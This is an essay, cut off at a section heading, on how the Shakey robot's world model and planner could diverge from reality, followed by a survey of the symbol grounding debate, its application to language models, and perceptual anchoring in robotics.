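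To find a box's lower corners, the program LOBLOC needs a rough position for the box and a view of at least two of the corners, preferably three. The robot must be in the same room as the box, and its position relative to the walls must be correct in the model to within about a foot. LOBLOC needs this accuracy because it uses the model to calculate where the wall meets the floor in the picture. It then erases everything above that line, including door frames and baseboards that it might otherwise confuse with the box.

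The program then divides the rest of the picture into regions and has to decide which one is the floor. It gives each region a score:

```
D² = (1 − A/Amax)² + (1 − R/Rmax)² + (1 − B/Bmax)² + ((Z − Zmin)/60)²
```

Here A is the region's area, R is the square of its perimeter divided by its area, B is its average brightness and Z is the height of its lowest point in the picture. The largest and smallest values come from all the regions in the picture, and the region with the lowest score counts as the floor. A region that is the largest, the brightest and the lowest, but has half the greatest R, scores 0.25. LOBLOC uses a similar score to find the faces of the box among the regions next to the floor. It then calculates the map coordinates of the corners, assuming the box is standing on the floor.

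These steps suited a bright floor and plain boxes. OBLOC, the routine for updating a box already in the model, gives LOBLOC the box's recorded position, then replaces that position with the measured one and a new error estimate. If somebody had carried the box to the other end of the room, the camera would point at the wrong place.

CLEARPATH looked for changes in brightness on the floor. It needed the robot's position and destination to work out which part of the picture showed the path. It also used the range finder to detect large objects nearby. SRI could suppress false alarms from the floor tiles by ignoring very short edges, but shadows and reflections still caused others.

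How Shakey interpreted a collision depended on whether the room's contents counted as known. After a bump in an unknown room, the routine PICBUMPED looked for an object to add to the model. In a room with known contents, it called PICLOC to recheck the robot's position, on the assumption that the robot had strayed. If the robot hit a new box in such a room, the system could therefore fail to record it.

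### Statements that depend on other statements

When the robot rolls away from BOX2, both its AT statement and the statement that it is next to the box have to change. A programmer might also add new predicates after ROLL has been written. To avoid rewriting every action routine whenever a predicate was added, SRI's April 1971 design singled out a set of primitive predicates for basic facts about rooms, walls, doors, objects and the robot, such as coordinates, headings, sizes and whether a door is open. Action routines have to update only the simple statements that use these predicates.

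The system stores each non-primitive statement with a list of the primitive statements it depends on. When a program retrieves a non-primitive statement, the system checks whether everything on its list is still in the model, and deletes the statement if anything is missing. Suppose NEXTTO(ROBOT,BOX2) depends on AT(ROBOT,23,27) and AT(BOX2,26,27). If the robot rolls to (20,27), ROLL replaces the first AT statement. ROLL needs no code to update the NEXTTO statement, because the system deletes it the next time a program looks it up.

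The rule can delete statements that are still true. If a landmark picture changes the robot's recorded position from 23 to 22.9, the rule deletes NEXTTO along with the old AT statement, although the robot is still beside the box. The rule also cannot add statements, so if the robot has rolled up to BOX1, some routine still has to enter that fact. And if a programmer leaves something off a statement's list, the statement can stay in the model after it has become false.

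SRI's routines did some of this work directly. PUSH1 and ROLL2 deleted NEXTTO statements, and BLOCK replaced UNBLOCKED with BLOCKED, although none of these predicates is on the design's list of primitive predicates. Deletion alone would not have been enough. If BLOCKED depended on the coordinates of BOX2, pushing the box away would delete BLOCKED, but nothing would restore UNBLOCKED. STRIPS could then not plan a route through the open doorway, because GOTHRUDR requires UNBLOCKED and the operator for clearing a door requires BLOCKED.

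## Where Shakey's goals came apart from the world

After Shakey finished pushing a box in front of a door, BLOCK, the routine that had ordered the push, also recorded in the robot's model that the door was blocked. A goal formula could therefore be true in the model even if the door was not actually blocked, and the model and the world could differ in several other ways. SRI's descriptions of the programs and the initial model are detailed enough to work out by hand how each failure could happen and what an onlooker would notice.

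### Success that the routine itself asserted

Nilsson reprints only a two-sentence description of BLOCK, without the code. The description includes no test of the box's position before the routine replaced UNBLOCKED with BLOCKED in the model, but BLOCK may have run one, since SRI's general rule was that a calling routine checks its results.

Suppose there was none, and other boxes hemmed in BOX2. In the initial model BOX2 is at (26,27), nearly 12 feet from the wall with the door DPDPCLK. PUSH fails without moving anything because Shakey cannot get behind the box. BLOCK then writes BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2), PLANEX finds the last row of its table true, and the run ends in success. The model now has BOX2 blocking the door while still at (26,27). A theorem prover would find no contradiction, because none of the 170 initial statements connects BLOCKED with coordinates.

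A test inside BLOCK would have caught this case but could miss others. PUSH1 derives the box's position from the robot's estimate of its own position. If wheel slip makes that estimate wrong by 3 feet, the box's coordinates will be wrong too, and a test that compares them with the target can still pass. A picture of the doorway after the push would have been better evidence, but SRI's scenario doesn't include one.

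Even a push that works as intended can fail to block a doorway. By default, PUSH succeeds if the box ends up within 2 feet of its target. Shakey's model gives BOX2 a radius of 1.5 feet, so the box is at most 3 feet across. The doorway is 5 feet wide, so if the box ends up 2 feet to one side of the middle, at least 3 feet stay clear. Shakey's platform is 2 feet wide, so the robot could probably drive through a doorway that its model lists as blocked.

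If a door is wrongly marked BLOCKED, Shakey would never try to go through it, because the operator for doing so requires UNBLOCKED. The error keeps Shakey away from the place where it might discover the mistake, and the only sign may be a detour. A false UNBLOCKED statement is easier to discover, since Shakey drives up to the door and encounters the box. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) acknowledge in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the execution monitor did not allow for sensor error or look for more data when it could not determine whether a statement was true.

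### What it meant for a room to be known

A box in a known room gets the name of the nearest object on record, and six of the seven rooms start out as known. This rule can fail even if nobody swaps two boxes. BOX1 is on record at (25,22) and BOX2 at (26,27). If somebody moves BOX2 to (29,23), it is 5 feet from its own recorded position but about 4.1 feet from BOX1's, so it gets the name BOX1. The model then has BOX1 in the wrong place and BOX2 at its old position, where there is no longer a box.

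In the descriptions that Nilsson reprints, the movement routines don't call the program with this rule while Shakey is in a known room. But OBLOC, which PUSH2 can call, makes a similar assumption, because it records whatever box it finds near BOX2's recorded position as BOX2. After a swap, Shakey would push the wrong box to the door and every later test would pass. Shakey could not have used the model to tell the two boxes apart, because it gives them the same shape and radius. Later systems treated keeping a name attached to one physical object as a separate problem.

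SRI also assumed that a known room would never contain anything new, so Shakey didn't use its camera to check the path ahead in known rooms. This saved time, since the camera took about ten seconds after being switched on before it could take a picture. If somebody leaves a chair between Shakey and BOX2, Shakey hits it, backs away and corrects its own position from a landmark. But the chair is still missing from the model, so the path planner can choose nearly the same path again. Shakey could then drive into the chair repeatedly until a limit on repetitions stopped the routine.

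The same assumption can make a goal look unmet when a person would say it was met. If someone puts a new box in front of DPDPCLK, the model still lists the doorway as clear.

According to SRI's report, Shakey "knows that he will never encounter any new objects" outside the mystery room. In the program, this knowledge is just the word KNOWN in a ROOMSTATUS statement, which makes some routines skip taking a picture. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against such names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) and called them wishful mnemonics. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics*, a glossary entry on the phrase, gives UNDERSTAND and GOAL as examples of names that programmers choose without evidence that the component does what the word means. A suggestive name makes it easy for the programmer to assume that the symbol means what the English word means. If SRI had called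 the room status SKIPPICTURES and the result of a push BLOCKROUTINEENDED, a reader would have been quicker to ask whether the door had been checked.

### A building arranged for the camera

SRI painted each box a uniform red, grey or white, with no markings. The first boxes included black surfaces for contrast, but the range finder depended on reflected light, so SRI used red instead, which looked dark to the camera and still reflected enough. Light walls, a light floor and evenly spaced fluorescent lamps nearly eliminated shadows and kept the illumination in the computer room within a range of about 2.5 to 1. SRI also chose floor tiles with no detectable markings, but CLEARPATH still raised false alarms.

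A darker floor could have put false coordinates into the model. LOBLOC picks the region with the lowest score as the floor, which favors large, bright regions low in the picture. Take an invented case in which the floor is the largest and lowest region but only a third as bright as the white side of a box. The side of the box has half the floor's area, and its lowest point is 15 lines higher in the picture. If the two regions get the same score for shape, which can then be left out, the rest is:

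```
floor:        (1 − 1/3)²              = 0.44
side of box:  (1 − 1/2)² + (15/60)²   = 0.31
```

LOBLOC would mistake the side of the box for the floor and then look for the box among the regions around it. Shakey might head for a bare patch of floor, with the wrong position recorded in its model alongside a small error estimate. The model had no statements describing the lighting or the color of the floor, so no program could test whether the robot was still in the kind of room SRI had designed its vision for.

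### Effects missing from the lists

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. It grows quickly for a programmer who relies on logic alone. With 8 actions and 20 kinds of statement, the programmer has up to 160 combinations to cover.

Fikes and Nilsson recall that logicians had not yet worked out formal methods for reasoning by default. The two wanted a planner that worked, so they settled for a representation they describe as "ad hoc". In it, an operator changes only what its lists mention, a rule they call the STRIPS assumption. The programmer still has to list everything that changes.

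The operators that Raphael and colleagues print for Shakey leave out some changes. Suppose the goal is for BOX2 to block two doors of room RCLK at once, DPDPCLK and DMYSCLK. A two-step plan satisfies the planner:

```
BLOCK(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)
BLOCK(DMYSCLK, RCLK, BOX2)
```

The second step deletes the box's old coordinates and the statement that DMYSCLK is clear. It leaves BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) in place because BLOCK's delete list does not include BLOCKED. The model then contains both BLOCKED statements, and STRIPS can prove the goal. But the doors are in different walls, with their centers about 10 feet apart, and the box is at most 3 feet across, so it cannot block both. The action routine, as SRI describes it, updates the model in the same way during execution, so PLANEX would report success while DPDPCLK was unblocked.

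Adding BLOCKED to the delete list would fix only half of this. Once the box has left DPDPCLK, the model also needs the statement that DPDPCLK is clear again. BLOCK's parameters are the new door, the room and the box, so its add list can't refer to the door the box used to block. A programmer could add a parameter for the old door, but would then need a separate operator for a box that wasn't blocking any door.

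PUSH3, which pushes a box next to an object or a doorway, has the opposite gap. It adds the statement that the box is next to the doorway but doesn't delete the statement that the doorway is UNBLOCKED. STRIPS can then plan for Shakey to drive through a doorway immediately after pushing a box up to it. Shakey would detect the error when it encountered the box.

Fikes and Nilsson call their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and note that many years passed before Vladimir Lifschitz and others gave it a satisfactory formal meaning. In the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, Nilsson calls the same rules a practical solution and observes that most modern planners use them or something derived from them. These judgments are compatible. The method works well when the lists of effects are complete, and a formal semantics can define what a correct list is, but a person still has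 to identify the effects.

### Changes during an action

STRIPS modeled actions as instantaneous and as the only source of change, and PLANEX searched its table only between actions. Suppose Shakey is pushing BOX2 toward DPDPCLK when a person puts another box in the doorway. PUSH1 tests only the whiskers, the pushbar and the position of BOX2, so it cannot detect the new box until BOX2 hits it. PLANEX tests the goal once after BLOCK ends and then stops, so if somebody drags BOX2 away a minute later, the model still lists the door as blocked.

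Searching the table more often would have had limited benefit. PLANEX could not have tested the robot's position halfway through a roll, because any program that read the position had to wait for the movement to end. It could have tested other stored statements at any time, but the result would not change until some routine took a reading and updated the statement.

### Weak vision or the wrong representation

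The builders' judgments support two explanations, one of which is that the equipment was too weak. In 1966 SRI decided against extensive research on visual pattern recognition because it considered existing methods more than adequate for the project. A few years later, a project report reprinted by Nilsson described the group's first step toward general vision as "very small indeed". Peter Hart, another member of the team, recalls in the article by Kuipers and colleagues that very little vision technology was available, so SRI had to start its own vision effort. The main memory of Shakey's first computer was smaller than the cache, the small fast memory beside the processor, in most laptops of the 2010s. Hart also says that the robot's overall capabilities fell short of the original aims.

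In their retrospective on STRIPS, Shakey's planner, Fikes and Nilsson emphasize how it represented the world. They describe it as extremely limited and list a single agent, static surroundings and instantaneous actions among its assumptions. They also suggest that such severe simplifications may have been necessary for any early progress. Brooks went further and argued that the central world model itself was the mistake.

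We can separate the two diagnoses by imagining Shakey with a perfect camera and a modern computer but its original planner and action routines. Dark floors would no longer matter. The robot could also take a picture before every movement, so SRI would have little reason to assume that known rooms stay the same. But STRIPS would still allow a model in which one box blocks two doors, and BLOCK would still record its result without a picture of the doorway until a programmer changed it. If someone swapped two identical boxes while the robot was in another room, even a perfect picture would not show which was which. Better equipment would therefore remove the reasons for some of SRI's shortcuts, but fixing the gaps in the operators would require new operators.

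SRI came close to trying the other half of this experiment, a better planner on a faster computer. In *Research on Problem-Solving Systems*, Wilkins (1985) applied the SIPE planner to a mobile robot's tasks in five rooms and a hallway at SRI. The model had 222 predicate statements, about half of which SIPE deduced from the others. For one problem, fetching an object from a distant room and delivering it to a desk in another, SIPE took 35 seconds to produce a plan detailed enough to command the robot's motors. STRIPS had needed 14 minutes for one of its seven-step plans, although the problems are too different for an exact comparison.

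SIPE also relied less on complete lists of effects, because its 25 deductive operators could work out further consequences, such as the location of an object on top of something else. In *High-Level Planning In A Mobile Robot Domain* (1986), Wilkins calls a redesign of this deductive ability the most significant addition to the planner.

But the plan ran on a simulator. In October 1985 Wilkins had not yet connected any of the proposed vision, ultrasound or bumper programs to SIPE, and a person reported unexpected events by typing predicates at a terminal. Wilkins describes a gap between the "conceptual entities" of the planner and the "perceptual entities" of the lower-level routines. The work is good evidence that faster computers and richer descriptions of actions improve planning, but since no sensor supplied any of the predicates, it doesn't show whether better vision would have kept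 them true.

Wilkins proposed a remedy for the delay in noticing changes. The planner would send its predictions to sensor programs, which would run alongside it and interrupt it when their readings didn't match. In a hallway that should be clear, the ultrasound program would report any object ahead. When the robot approached a box it was about to push, the program would report if nothing was there. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* describes a different approach, which SRI tested on its later robot Flakey in a space-station scenario. Flakey could start acting on a partial plan and change its goals as the situation changed, so it depended less on detailed predictions about rooms it had not yet reached.

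## The symbol grounding problem in cognitive science

When Wilkins tested SIPE, a person at a terminal typed in unexpected events as predicates. The symbols stood for doors and boxes only because that person and the people who wrote the program knew what they meant. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how symbols could have meaning without people to interpret them. He was concerned with theories of the human mind, because an influential view held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. If so, a person's thoughts would need a meaning that no outside reader supplies.

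Harnad notes that artificial intelligence in general does not face this problem, since a program can do useful work with symbols that mean nothing to it, but he expects that grounding them might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### Definitions that lead only to more symbols

The argument applies to symbol systems in a strict sense. Such a system has tokens with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules for combining them that depend only on the shapes. People must also be able to interpret the whole system consistently. STRIPS comes close to this description. Its theorem prover matches BLOCKED with BLOCKED because the two strings are identical, and people can read the resulting formulas as statements about rooms. A thermostat doesn't fit the description because, although it switches on the furnace below 70 degrees, it stores no rule whose parts could appear in other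 rules.

Harnad takes his first example from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines carrying out by hand every step of a program that answers questions in Chinese. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet Searle would not understand a word. He concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding. But Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, points out that the person in the room is only one part of the system, and the whole might understand something that this part does not. According to Müller, Searle's example still leaves researchers to explain how the whole system could understand.

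Harnad's own example is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. An adult learning Chinese as a second language might make some progress with it, much as codebreakers do, by using word frequencies and guesses about what the writers discussed. Someone with no first language would go from one meaningless string to another indefinitely. Harnad adds that all of Chinese literature would not help either. The argument has four steps:

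1. A symbol system handles its symbols by shape alone.
2. The shapes are arbitrary, so they give no clue to what the symbols stand for.
3. A definition connects a symbol only to other symbols, which have the same problem.
4. Any meaning must therefore come from outside the symbols, and in ordinary programs it comes from the people who interpret them.

Harnad argues that the obvious solution, connecting the symbols to the world with a camera, for instance, treats the hardest part of the problem as a minor addition. Shakey's history supports this argument, since SRI had to arrange floors, lamps and paint before the robot could reliably find a box.

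Harnad is less convincing when he also describes the frame problem as a symptom of ungrounded symbols. Shakey's operators allowed one box to block two doors at once, which seems like the kind of error he has in mind. But the error was in the planner's lists of effects, and a better view of the doorways would not have corrected them.

### Building "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes"

Harnad's proposal starts with two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination means judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Identification means giving the same name to every member of a category, such as calling every horse "horse" whatever its size or position.

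Discrimination requires iconic representations, internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. A system could compare two horses by superimposing their icons and measuring the mismatch. But icons don't help much with identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The icon of a pony seen from behind may resemble a donkey's icon more than a racehorse's.

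A categorical representation therefore keeps only the invariant features, which reliably distinguish members of a category from things people might confuse with them. Some feature detectors may be innate, but Harnad thinks people learn most of them. He suggests a neural network as the learning mechanism. It receives icons, gets feedback about their names, and adjusts its connections until it names them correctly.

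Suppose that a learner can already identify horses and stripes in this way. The names "horse" and "stripes" are then grounded, and the learner can define a new one:

```
"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"
```

Someone who has never seen a zebra could use this description to recognize one. The new word gets its grounding from the two old ones. Harnad holds that the rest of a language can grow in the same way from a grounded set of elementary words and a few logical terms such as "not" and "all".

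The zebra example could be tested by training a system on horses and stripes, with no zebras in the training data, and then showing it a zebra. Success would be evidence that the description picks out the right animals, but failure would be harder to interpret because the "horse" detector might have learned to rely on a plain brown coat.

Some philosophers and psychologists doubted that the members of an everyday category share any invariant features. Harnad replied that nobody had looked for them properly, because general methods for learning patterns were still new. He also said the features could be provisional. People might learn "gold" from shiny yellow metal, discover that some of it is fool's gold, and change how they identify gold while keeping the word.

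### What a learned detector would add to Shakey

If SRI had photographed thousands of doorways, labeled each picture "blocked" or "clear", and trained a network on them, Shakey could have pointed its camera at DPDPCLK after a push and used the network's output to choose which statement went into the model. A failed push would not have counted as a success merely because the routine had ended. The name BLOCKED would still have been arbitrary, but the pictures, rather than a reader's understanding of English, would have determined when the symbol applied.

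BLOCKED is harder to build from simpler categories than "zebra" is. "Horse" and "stripes" describe the same animal, so joining them with "and" is enough. But "box and doorway" fits a picture of a box beside an open doorway as well as one of a box blocking it, so the robot would also need a grounded category for the relation "in front of". The 1990 paper leaves motor skills aside, although a robot could also learn what counts as blocked by driving at the doorway.

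Harnad would not consider the detector sufficient on its own, because he calls a set of names attached to sensory categories "an inert taxonomy" until the names can be combined into statements. A network that responds "blocked" to certain pictures cannot express "if this door is blocked, use the other one". Shakey could already combine symbols in this way, since STRIPS used BLOCKED with other predicates in formulas and plans.

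Connecting the detector to STRIPS would combine the two halves, but the result would still differ from Harnad's design, which has no independent symbolic level. In his design, the sensory features behind the names also constrain how the system manipulates the symbols. STRIPS would still reason from its lists of effects, and the detector would not affect that reasoning until the robot took a picture. Other predicates, such as PUSHABLE, would have no detector. A box detector would also respond to BOX1 and BOX2 alike, so it could not connect either name to a particular box.

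Harnad proposes two tests for a finished system. It must meet the formal definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He means abilities on a human scale, and he concedes that even a system that passes might lack subjective meaning. A doorway detector that agreed with a tape measure 99 times out of 100 would work well as a goal test in similar rooms, but that accuracy would be very weak evidence that the robot had passed Harnad's second test.

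### What would count as a solution

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, set a stricter standard, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition. A machine must develop the meanings of its symbols from scratch. Its designers may give it sensors, learning procedures and computing power, but they may not build in any meanings, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply them later.

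Harnad's own proposal fails by this standard. If people train the network with labeled examples, the categories come from whoever chose the examples and corrected the answers. In the doorway case, SRI's staff would have decided what "blocked" meant before training began. A network trained without labels still has biases that somebody built in, and a person has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. Taddeo and Floridi also consider letting one horse stand for all horses, so that the system needs no list of shared features. But something must still determine which animals that horse represents, and whether it represents them by having four legs or by being white.

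They examine eight proposals, some of them starting from Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis, and reject them all on these grounds. They add that the proposals may still work when engineers build them into robots. Their objection is therefore about where the meanings come from, and measuring a robot's accuracy could not answer it.

Müller thinks the condition cannot be met. A system can use a symbol rightly or wrongly only if it has a goal, because without one no result is better than another. Yet the condition seems to rule out both goals that a machine starts with and goals that somebody gives it. Animals would also have trouble meeting it, since evolution gave them innate drives. Müller applies this argument to Floridi's own later solution, in which a robot's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that correspond to its actions. If the robot has no goals, its states are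 no more meaningful than those of a sunflower turning toward the sun.

The roboticist Luc Steels took a much more practical view in a 2008 paper, declaring in its title that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. His evidence came from language games, in which robots communicate about objects around them and adjust their words and concepts depending on whether they succeed. In the passages that Müller quotes, Steels requires the robots to have bodies and sensors and to work without human intervention once the experiment starts. These experiments can show that machines can develop a shared, usable vocabulary without a person labeling every object.

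Müller objects that the programmers still decided what counts as success and chose the settings that made it possible. He compares the result to a model of lactation, which produces no milk. The comparison is persuasive if meaning requires an experience of understanding, but less so if meaning depends on what symbols do, since a simulation of sorting mail can actually sort mail. Müller divides the problem into a hard part and an easy part. The hard part, how physical processes give rise to meaning, involves conscious experience and may be badly posed. The easy part, which he thinks researchers should work on, is to explain and reproduce the role meaning plays in behavior.

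Other philosophers hope to explain meaning entirely through causes, use and history. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the main requirements of such theories. An internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use the state for that reason. The state must also have acquired this function through selection or learning, which makes error possible. Cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so their activity is an error when there is no edge.

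On this view, even Shakey's BLOCKED might have had a modest meaning. SRI designed the routines to add the statement when a box stood at a door, and the planner used it to avoid that door. After a failed push, the statement was false and served this function poorly. Taddeo and Floridi would reply that SRI had supplied the function. But where a meaning came from and whether the machine now has it are separate questions, a distinction Coelho Mollo and Millière draw for language models.

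Wojciech Kryszak raised a better objection in a comment on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about the paper. Engineers also tune the internal states of an industrial controller to guide successful behavior, so under the theory, nearly every control system may have meaningful states. A supporter could accept this, because the theory does not imply that such a system understands anything. That leads to a question from *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023): what has a theory of reference achieved if it provides no evidence of understanding? One possible answer, from Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, is that a good theory should distinguish meaning from mere correlation, explain errors, and help predict what happens when someone changes an internal state.

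### Whether a language model's words refer to anything

A language model trained only on text resembles Harnad's dictionary learner, but with far more text to learn from. It represents each word or part of a word as a vector (a list of numbers), and training adjusts these numbers so that the model predicts the next piece of text more accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether such vectors can be about anything outside language, and call this the vector grounding problem.

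The vectors are less arbitrary than Shakey's predicate names, because words with similar uses get similar vectors. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière review, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few color words with their numerical color codes, then asked it for the codes of others. The model did well, which indicates that relations among its words match relations among colors. But such a match does not establish reference. For example, the numbers of seven rooms along a corridor have the same order as the days of the week, but they don't refer to days.

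Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for causes and history as well. In its final form, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions. Internal states must carry information through a connection to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the text models learn from is written by people who deal with the world. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because they learned the word from others. For the second, the paper relies mainly on fine-tuning, the further training in which people rank a model's answers partly for truthfulness. Internal states that help to produce true answers then tend to persist.

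The second condition is more doubtful in practice, because raters can reward only what looks true. If they share a mistake, training favors the false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state may have the function of tracking the truth and still perform it badly, but someone would still have to show that training selected for truth rather than for the raters' approval.

Harnad rejected their argument in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He agrees that people can learn most words through other words. By his account, about 1,000 directly grounded words could define the rest of a dictionary. But a learner has to ground those first words by recognizing and handling the things they name. A blind person can learn about color from sighted people because the person's other words already rest on direct experience. A text-only model has no directly grounded words, so its words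 have meaning only for the people who read them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that linking words to sensory representations only links one representation to another. They imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what millions of people saw, heard and did. The model would richly connect words to sights and movements, but it would never have interacted with the world itself. This argument counts against the idea that adding pictures is enough to ground words. It is weaker against Harnad, who requires that a system be able to recognize and handle the actual objects.

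The disagreement is partly about the word "grounding". Harnad means an ability to deal with the things words name, while Coelho Mollo and Millière mean a relation that makes an internal state be about something. A text-only model could satisfy the second definition and fail the first. For example, it might correctly explain what it takes to block a door, but somebody would still have to tell it where the box was.

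Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that a direct connection to things in the world is what matters, but maintains that the problem is still unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that any such connection arises because people leave patterns in text when they use words to refer to things, and training turns those patterns into stable numerical relations.

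Putting a language model in a robot does not automatically ground the model's words. SayCan, a 2022 system, used a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the model on whether the steps succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière see no reason why the robot's body should ground the model's words. In the blog post, they consider newer vision-language-action models more promising because training connects images, instructions and movements with successful results. Harnad also thinks a language model that was an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if its abilities came close to a human's.

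### Looking for grounding inside trained models

Experiments on a model's internal states can test the narrower claim that a particular state carries information and affects the output. Researchers have done this with models trained only on lists of moves in board games such as Othello. These models develop internal states that track the board and affect which moves the models predict. However, the list of moves in such a game determines the whole position, while no list of instructions determines whether somebody has moved BOX2 since the last picture.

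In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between words and their surroundings in small models trained from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts included notes about what was happening. The researchers gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that "book" in a note and "book" in speech belonged together.

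To test the models, the researchers compared how surprising a spoken word was after a matching note and after a note about something else. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word. Averaged over 100 nouns and many contexts, the gain from a matching note is:

```
gain = surprisal(word | other note) − surprisal(word | matching note)
```

As an invented example, suppose "book" has a probability of 2% after a matching note and 0.5% after a note about a toy. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 3.9 and 5.3, so the gain is 1.4. A gain of zero would mean the matching note made "book" no more likely than the toy note did.

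The gain grew during training in transformers, the usual architecture of language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer architecture. The LSTM, an older kind of network, showed little gain. Memorizing which codes occur together could explain part of the result. Early in training, a word's gain became more strongly correlated with how often its two codes appeared in the same passage, but this correlation later weakened while the gain kept growing.

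Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the effect. A transformer's attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and some heads in the middle layers carried information from the note to the position just before the spoken word. Switching these heads off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it (4.76). This is good evidence that the selected heads help produce the effect.

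It is weaker evidence of grounding in Harnad's sense, because the notes are also text. The model has learned to map one set of symbols to another, which someone learning from a dictionary could also do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments can be viewed as studies of how symbols connect to one another.

They therefore repeated the work with photographs, using an image network trained only on pictures. The effect was smaller but still present. Late in training, switching off the heads that met the stricter of their two definitions of relevance raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87. The parts of a picture that show an object thus help the model predict the object's name, which is fairly close to what Harnad wanted from a categorical representation.

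However, the pictures came from a fixed collection, and the models did not act on anything in them. The researchers also found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model for images and text, but testing their effects systematically at that size remains an open problem. Naming a box also requires less than judging where it stands, because a head that carries information from a box in the picture to the word "box" could work perfectly whether the box was in front of the door or beside it.

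## Keeping a name attached to one physical object

A robot that has to block a door with BOX2 must detect boxes and also tell which one is BOX2. The name stays the same while the camera's view of the box changes with every movement, and sometimes the box goes out of sight. Anchoring means creating and maintaining the link between a symbol for an object and the sensor data from that object. Every robot with a symbolic planner needs this link, but Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, found no earlier systematic study of it as a problem in its own right. They illustrated their definition with an unmanned aircraft for watching traffic and a mobile robot in an office.

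### What an anchor contains

Coradeschi and Loutfi set out the parts of the definition in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*. A symbol system contains names for individual things, such as cup-22, and predicates, such as "red". A perceptual system produces percepts, each of which is a collection of measurements that the system assumes come from one object, for example from one region of a camera image. Attributes are the measurable properties of percepts, such as color or size.

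A grounding relation connects predicates with attribute values. In an example from *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019), the color attribute is a histogram of how much of the object falls into each color range. The predicate "red" applies if the sixth range has the highest count.

An anchor joins the two systems for one object at one moment. For an invented cup, it might look like this:

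```
symbol:     cup-22
percept:    region 14 of the latest image
signature:  color red, width 8 cm, position (1.2, 0.4)
```

The signature is the best current estimate of the object's properties, and it stays in the anchor while the object is out of view. The grounding relation covers only predicates that describe a single object, such as "red", which it can connect to a measurement. BLOCKED relates a door, a room and a box, so a robot would need a separate test that uses the anchors of all three.

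### Find, track and reacquire

Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, in *Have another look*, describe how a robot uses anchors when it searches a burnt building for dangerous gas bottles. Suppose its plan contains the step GoNear(b1), where b1 is a tall green gas bottle. Three operations connect b1 to the camera image:

| Operation | Input | Output | Possible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A symbol and a description | An anchor that links the symbol to a matching percept | Nothing matches, or several things do |
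| Track | The anchor of an object in view, and new sensor data | The same anchor with an updated percept and signature | Two objects overlap in the image, and it becomes unclear which is which |
| Reacquire | The anchor of an object that has been out of view | The same anchor with a new percept | Nothing matches, several things do, or the wrong thing does |

Find gives the steering routine a position to head for, track updates that position as the robot moves, and reacquire restores the link if something temporarily hides the bottle.

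The distinction between complete and partial matches goes back to Coradeschi and Saffiotti's *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action* (2001). If the description includes a mark and the robot sees a bottle without one, the match is only partial because the mark may be on the far side. For such cases, Broxvall and colleagues used a planner, which produced a plan to look at the bottle from several positions until the mark came into view.

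Looking again doesn't help when two objects both match the description completely. If the task calls for any red cup, the robot can take either. If it calls for the cup the robot saw earlier, the description isn't enough to identify it, and Broxvall and colleagues leave open how to improve it. This difficulty matters most for Reacquire, which always has to find one particular object.

In one test, the robot anchored one of two identical gas bottles, left the room and came back. Errors in its position estimate had grown so much that it could no longer tell which bottle stood at the recorded place. The planner had it correct the estimate, after which it picked the right bottle. This worked because the bottles had not moved. If someone had swapped them, the correction would have led the robot to the wrong one.

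Many later systems start from the sensor data instead of a request. An operation called acquire creates an anchor with an arbitrary name for any percept that matches no existing anchor. Such a system also has to delete anchors, or its model fills up with objects that are no longer there. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot that patrolled corridors with a camera and an electronic nose. Each anchor had a "life" value, which fell whenever the robot expected to see the object and didn't. When the value ran out, the robot deleted the anchor.

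This robot encountered two green garbage cans that looked alike and stored a smell of ethanol in the anchor for one of them. The smell stayed in the anchor while new images replaced the old ones, which is useful as long as the anchor stays with the right can. If the robot confused the two cans, the model would attribute the ethanol to the wrong one.

### Two cups and one threshold

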